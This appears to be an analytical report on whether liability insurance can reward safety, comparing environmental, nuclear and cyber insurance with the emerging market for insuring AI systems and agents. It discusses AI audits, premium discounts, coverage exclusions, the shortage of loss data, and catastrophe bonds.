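Chinese authorities introduced environmental liability insurance at different times in different places. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used these differences in timing to compare firms before and after the insurance was introduced. It found that firms made less effort to treat their water pollution afterward. The decline was smaller in regions with strict supervision, which suggests that inspectors partly made up for what the insurers failed to do. The study measured treatment effort, so it does not show how much additional damage resulted.

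The Chinese city of Shenzhen required makers of circuit boards and electroplated goods to buy pollution insurance. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang compared these manufacturers with firms in other industries and with firms in a neighboring city that had no such rule. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72 percent.

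Yet only about half the firms bought the insurance, and buyers committed about 0.09 more violations a year than the other firms. Cassidy and colleagues think firms cleaned up because they expected future premiums to depend on past violations, while being insured made buyers somewhat less careful. The rule may also have convinced firms that officials were watching their industry more closely, which would explain equally well why firms without insurance improved.

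### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers started with almost no data on past losses. US utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not supply enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, settled who would be liable for an accident and provided government money for damage beyond the insurers' limits. Insurers pooled their funds in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover.

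American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants regularly. It uses the inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, the factor correlates with reports by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations usually keeps private. This is good evidence that the inspectors can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, but it doesn't show whether the surcharge makes plants safer.

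Later evidence also supports the insurers' early view of the overall danger. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied about one accident with core damage per 400 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for a year. The government's 1975 Rasmussen Report had estimated one per 20,000. In a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the government's one every 200 years. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of actual events at plants that produced an estimate much closer to the insurers'.

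But a premium usually includes a margin for uncertainty. An insurer that knows little and charges more to be safe will appear to predict many accidents, so the insurers' success may partly reflect caution. Their figure of one in 400 also fits only the early decades. US commercial reactors have run for several thousand reactor-years without another meltdown since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so that figure would now be far too pessimistic.

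Trout gives insurers much of the credit for the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents since then. Their share is hard to establish because every plant has both a federal license and compulsory insurance, which leaves researchers no uninsured plants for comparison. Operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island to police one another, and they lose revenue whenever a reactor shuts down, whatever their insurers charge. The insurers bear only part of the risk, and the most that American Nuclear Insurers will pay has hardly grown since 1957 after inflation.

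### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of policies for data breaches, which companies began buying after a 2002 California law required them to disclose leaks of personal information. It is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, according to *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026). In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and offer discounts for them.

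Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that most cyber insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and sector, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers asked about security in long questionnaires, but the answers missed important details. For example, a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if some old accounts lacked it. Insurers that examined security more closely risked losing customers to rivals that asked for less.

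Insurers learned less from claims than they should have. After an attack, an insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which defenses had been in place, because victims could use the record in court. Trout agrees that this was a problem and adds that some lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company. Without those records, insurers cannot work out a fair discount for a defense.

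Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, then surged. Insurers did not foresee the wave of claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

Trout replies that insurers have priced the risk well overall. He cites the loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned), which was 32.4 percent in 2017, lower than in earlier years, even though that year's NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. He attributes a jump in loss ratios in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when a sudden move to remote work left companies exposed. Loss ratios have since returned to their earlier level.

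The pandemic cannot explain a surge that was already under way in 2019. A low loss ratio also does not show that premiums reward security. If an insurer charges every retailer of a certain size $20,000 and pays out an average of $10,000 per policy, its loss ratio is only 50 percent, but no retailer can lower its premium by improving its defenses. Trout accepts that good overall results are weak evidence that insurers price individual customers accurately. Those results are also partly due to policies that exclude or limit the largest losses.

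His evidence about newer methods is a more direct response to the criticism. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some controls to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. A requirement can work even if the insurer doesn't know what discount the control deserves, because a customer that refuses it gets no cover. The insurer still has to check that the control is in place, and CSIS maintains that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature without developing a way to check.

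### Why some insurers did better than others

Insurers had the most success where they could check what they were rewarding. A tank's age and number of walls are recorded, and an owner cannot change them with paperwork. A device in a car records driving directly. Computer defenses are harder to judge because their value depends on how well a company sets them up and maintains them.

Tank insurers could also predict fairly well which tanks would leak. Yin and colleagues cite a study of several hundred Californian sites in which over three-quarters of leaks came from tanks or pipes more than 15 years old. Leaks were common enough to provide useful data, and corrosion works the same way each year. Cyber insurers had plenty of claims too, but attackers change their methods as defenses improve, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones.

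Where losses are rare, insurers can estimate risk from engineering analysis instead of past losses, as they did for nuclear power. But they can model only the dangers they have thought of. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout reports that the price per dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold afterward.

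Clear liability also matters. US states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and Trout credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, although technology was changing too. Some states later passed "no-fault" laws that limited drivers' liability for the accidents they caused. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these limits raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. Victims of data breaches who sue often have to show that the company was careless, so an insurer can save money by keeping evidence of carelessness out of court as well as by preventing the breach.

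## AI insurance in practice and the shortage of loss data

AI insurers have too few claims to base premiums on customers' past losses, so several examine the customer's AI system instead. One of these, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025. It insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, and offers a safety standard, an audit and a liability policy as one package.

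### How AIUC ties price to safety

The standard, AIUC-1, combines existing frameworks, such as the EU AI Act, with safeguards that an auditor can check. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The company restricts the payment tools the agent can use, limits its transactions and logs every tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent pay unauthorized refunds or open restricted data. The audit report lists what failed, what the company fixed and the results of the retest.

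Pricing is the last step. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects systems that pass the audit to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formula for the premium. The insurer roughly estimates the probability of a loss from test results, then multiplies it by the likely size of the loss and by how much the customer uses AI. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers fail together.

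Tests can measure how often an AI agent makes a mistake, but insurers need claims data to learn how often a mistake leads to a loss. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year, and tests show that it wrongly promises a refund in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 times a year. If one mistake in ten leads to a claim and each claim costs $5,000, the expected annual loss is $50,000, and a safeguard that halves the error rate justifies a $25,000 discount. If one mistake in a hundred leads to a claim, the same safeguard justifies a discount of only $2,500.

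AIUC offers policies of up to $50 million. It had raised only $15 million when it launched, so other insurers presumably carry most of the risk. Goldman reports that AIUC was already working with several customers and insurance partners but would not name them. No premium schedule or claims results appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether customers with better audits pay lower premiums or have smaller losses.

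Its competitors use different information. Armilla examines a system's architecture, training data, setting and controls, and follows trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists Chaucer and Axis Capital as insurers behind Armilla's policies, which now cover up to $25 million. Testudo, backed by the Lloyd's of London market, began selling to mid-sized companies in January 2026. It compiles data on AI lawsuits and probably uses them in setting prices, but it is unclear how much a customer's own safeguards affect those prices.

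According to CSIS, Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. If the insurer pays whenever such a tool makes more errors than promised, the evaluation measures the insured loss directly, so the insurer doesn't have to estimate how many errors lead to lawsuits.

### The spread of exclusions

Most of the market is moving away from AI risk. Older business policies generally cover AI losses because they don't exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and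 advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy.

CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could trigger the exclusion just by alleging that AI was involved. The filings somewhat overstate how much AI coverage insurers are withdrawing, since an insurer may never use an approved exclusion, and AIG has no current plans to do so.

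Exclusions apply equally to careful and careless customers, so they cannot reward safety as premiums can. They do remove moral hazard, but judgment-proof deployers still have too little reason to be careful. Exclusions also leave insurers with less loss data, because insurers don't record losses that none of them covers.

A 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, helps explain the retreat. It rated generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. According to CSIS, generative AI meets one criterion, strains five and fails three, which are the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers and insurers know. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, but the average loss is a problem because the amounts at stake vary so widely. A chatbot's false statement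 cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. Audits can narrow the gap in knowledge, but insurers cannot use them to predict where in that range the next loss will fall.

### What the loss record leaves out

Reports of AI harm are plentiful, but few resemble claims from ordinary businesses, so they help little in pricing insurance for, say, a hospital's scheduling agent. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Most involve deepfakes or copyright, and the deployers who buy insurance through brokers barely appear. TIME likewise reports that, since 2023, incidents involving deepfake videos have outnumbered those from autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

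*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that insurers of law firms, one group of AI deployers, are seeing AI-related claims and rising losses. The Geneva Association expects AI losses in general to become frequent enough for insurers to price in the medium term.

Counts of lawsuits also vary widely. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a tally by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo of more than 700 US suits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025. Only 11.2 percent of them concerned copyright. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone. The totals depend on what the researchers counted as an AI lawsuit. To turn any of them into a rate, an insurer also needs to know how many companies used AI without being sued.

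An incident enters a loss record only if somebody makes a claim. The victim of a deepfake scam often cannot find the scammer to make a claim against them. A company whose coding agent deletes a database may restore a backup and tell no one. Trout and colleagues add that a faulty agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong answers, so its owner may not notice the failure. When an insurer pays for an AI accident under an old cyber policy, it may not record that AI was the cause.

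*Visible to the Court* (2026) compares an AI incident database with US federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26 percent of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. The gap in actual claims is probably smaller, because courts publish opinions in only some cases and many suits settle first. Still, an insurer that relied on legal records would learn least about these failures, which safety engineers work hardest to prevent.

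### Why ten clean years prove almost nothing

Even a complete record of claims would not be enough to show which developers are less likely to cause rare disasters. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and a safer rival has a 0.5 percent chance. The probability of ten years without a loss is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, for the first and 0.995¹⁰, or 0.951, for the second, so this outcome is only 1.05 times as likely for the safer developer. An insurer that began 50 percent sure it was insuring the safer developer would be 51 percent sure after ten years without a loss.

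The insurer would need about 595 years without a loss to reach odds of 20 to 1. Even the safer developer has only a 5 percent chance of going that long without one, and each loss would halve the odds in its favor. Allowing for losses, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 1,900 years on average.

The resulting discount is tiny. If developers were split evenly between the two kinds, the fair premium for the class would be $7.5 million a year. Ten years without a loss would have a credibility of 0.008 and would lower that premium by about $62,000. The safer developer's expected losses are $2.5 million a year below the class average, so the discount would be about a fortieth of the difference.

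Pooling records helps where there are many similar customers. A thousand deployers with the same safeguard accumulate 595 years of experience in about seven months, while five frontier developers would take 119 years. But pooling works only if customers' risks stay fairly stable and their losses are mostly independent, and neither is likely with AI.

Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, task length would grow roughly 500-fold over the three years of records that workers' compensation insurers use, and the oldest claims would concern products that hardly anyone still runs. A customer's risk can also change mid-policy. AIUC recommends a new assessment whenever a company switches models, gives an agent new permissions or connects it to new tools.

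Customers also depend on the same few models. Three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If a thousand deployers use one model, a year without a serious defect gives an insurer something closer to one observation than to a thousand. If the model fails, all thousand may file claims at once.

Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its outages and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). They concede that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's setup was at fault. The exclusion would also eliminate any discount for choosing a more reliable model, even though that choice is one of the most useful a deployer can make.

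Lawsuits often end months or years after the incident. A deployer that installed a dangerous agent in 2026 could still have a clean record when it renewed its policy in 2028. By the time the claims raised its premium, the deployer might already have replaced the agent.

### What could replace loss data

A test score justifies a discount only if customers with better scores go on to have lower losses. Insurers could check this by recording each score when a policy begins and comparing later claims, much as NCCI compared groups of employers. If the better-scoring half of customers has half as many claims for the same amount of AI use, an insurer would need about 60 claims to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An insurer with 4,000 customers and one claim a year per hundred customers would reach that number in 18 months. The shortage of data on ordinary accidents at deployers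 could therefore be temporary.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system, can reveal differences between systems. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar capability and got very different results, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed. The 60-claim comparison would show whether the developers with weaker safeguards also pay more in copyright claims. Customers may prepare for attacks they know are coming, so an insurer should check that systems with good scores also score well against attacks it has kept secret.

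Audits cover things that a red-team attack may miss, such as who is responsible for AI risk and whether staff can stop an agent quickly. US property insurers have long used a similar system for fire. They rely on a score from 0 to 105.5 that rates each community's fire department, water supply and emergency communications, and they charge less where the score is high. But insurers have had more than a century of fires to check such scores against. An AI auditor should first show that a second auditor would give the same company a similar score. To be worth paying for, the score should then predict claims better than the company's size, industry and red-team results do.

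Incident reports could capture some failures that never become claims. CSIS proposes a national database modeled on the one where US aviation workers report near misses. Medicine offers a precedent for pooling claims data. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, anesthesiologists and their insurers studied past claims together, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the safer practices identified through this work. Trout and colleagues report that patient deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, though other medical advances presumably helped.

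The anesthesiologists learned from actual claims. To show that AI near misses are as informative, researchers would have to test whether the types common in one year predict the next year's claims. Insurers also could not simply charge companies more for reporting more incidents, because that would penalize those with the best monitoring.

Even the overall trend is uncertain. AIUC's analysis suggests that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, because incidents doubled each year while use grew by about 350 percent a year. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The rate could also have fallen because people became less likely to report AI mistakes as AI became more familiar.

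Insurers can use scenario models to estimate losses that would hit many customers at once. For example, an insurer might suppose that a major model provider has a two-day outage and add up what each customer would lose. The insurer can use the total to decide how many users of one model it can afford to insure, and the estimate could justify a discount for a customer that keeps a second provider as backup. Real outages would show whether the predicted losses were about right and whether customers with backups lost less. For a disaster that has never happened, an insurer can use a scenario model to estimate the damage but has no record from which to estimate the probability.

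### A safety index for catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors cover AI risks that insurers will not. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond, and investors would put up money to pay for damage if a defined AI disaster occurs. In return, the developer would pay them each year. An independent index of the developer's safety practices would set part of that payment.

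The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand 10 to 14 percent a year in return, enough to cover the expected loss plus four to six times that amount for taking on a poorly understood risk. At those rates, a developer paying about $10 million a year would get roughly $70 million to $100 million of cover.

Such a high markup would strengthen the incentive. With a markup of five times the expected loss, a developer pays $12 million a year for a $100 million bond, made up of $2 million in expected losses and a $10 million markup. If a safeguard halved the risk and investors believed the index, the developer would pay $6 million. The safeguard would save it $6 million a year, although it prevents only $1 million of expected losses to investors.

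But the index would be very hard to validate, because it is meant to predict disasters for which 595 loss-free years would not be too much evidence to require. Researchers could check whether developers with better scores have fewer small incidents, such as containment failures during testing, which would be useful evidence if small and large failures have the same causes. Investors' willingness to buy the bonds would show only that they found the price attractive.

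### When one company sets the standard and sells the policy

AIUC's package of a standard, audits and insurance creates a conflict of interest. AIUC loses insurance customers if its standard is strict, so it has a short-term reason to be lenient. It also has a reason to write the standard around safeguards that suit its own audits. Kvist himself notes that Toyota does not run the crash tests for its cars. In 1894, insurers who wanted safer electrical equipment founded a separate organization, Underwriters Laboratories, to test it.

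Weil's argument that an insurer pays for its own leniency applies to AIUC only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. If its partners pay the claims while it earns a commission on each policy, it could profit from a bad audit for years. Goldman describes the audits as independent, and AIUC recommends in its consultation response that reviewers be independent of the people who build a system. An auditor who meets that standard may still depend on the company selling the insurance. It would help if the insurer that pays the claims chose the auditor, and if AIUC published audit scores alongside later claims, with customers' names removed.

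### How much a discount is worth

If a premium is 0.3 to 3 percent of the policy limit, a $100 million policy costs $300,000 to $3 million a year, and a 20 percent safety discount saves $60,000 to $600,000. AI Frontiers estimates that frontier developers each spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. For a developer that spends $300 million, a $600,000 saving is 0.2 percent of the budget. At the 6 to 10 percent that Trout expects for catastrophe cover, the discount would still be worth only $1.2 million to $2 million.

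The largest developers also face potential losses far greater than their insurance covers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. The fear of another such settlement is a much stronger incentive than any plausible premium discount.

A small deployer might respond to a discount. If its premium were 3 percent of a $5 million policy, it would pay $150,000 a year, and a 20 percent discount would save it $30,000, perhaps enough to pay for better logging or an outside test. At 0.3 percent, the same discount would save it $3,000, which would hardly cover the time spent on the audit.

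Deployers also bear much of the risk. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the previous 12 months' fees, though OpenAI separately protects customers against some intellectual property claims. Deployers cannot retrain the model, but they can control what an agent is allowed to do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing premiums on what an agent did and where, rather than on which product the customer bought. A deployer could then lower its premium by keeping the agent away from live databases, much as drivers with monitored policies can lower theirs by braking more gently.

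Passing the audit may be worth more to a company than the insurance discount. Kvist compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security certificate that startups use to win business customers. A single $500,000 contract won because of the certificate would bring in far more than the $30,000 a startup might save on insurance. But this benefit depends on customers trusting the certificate, which they may do long before anyone knows whether certified systems cause fewer losses.
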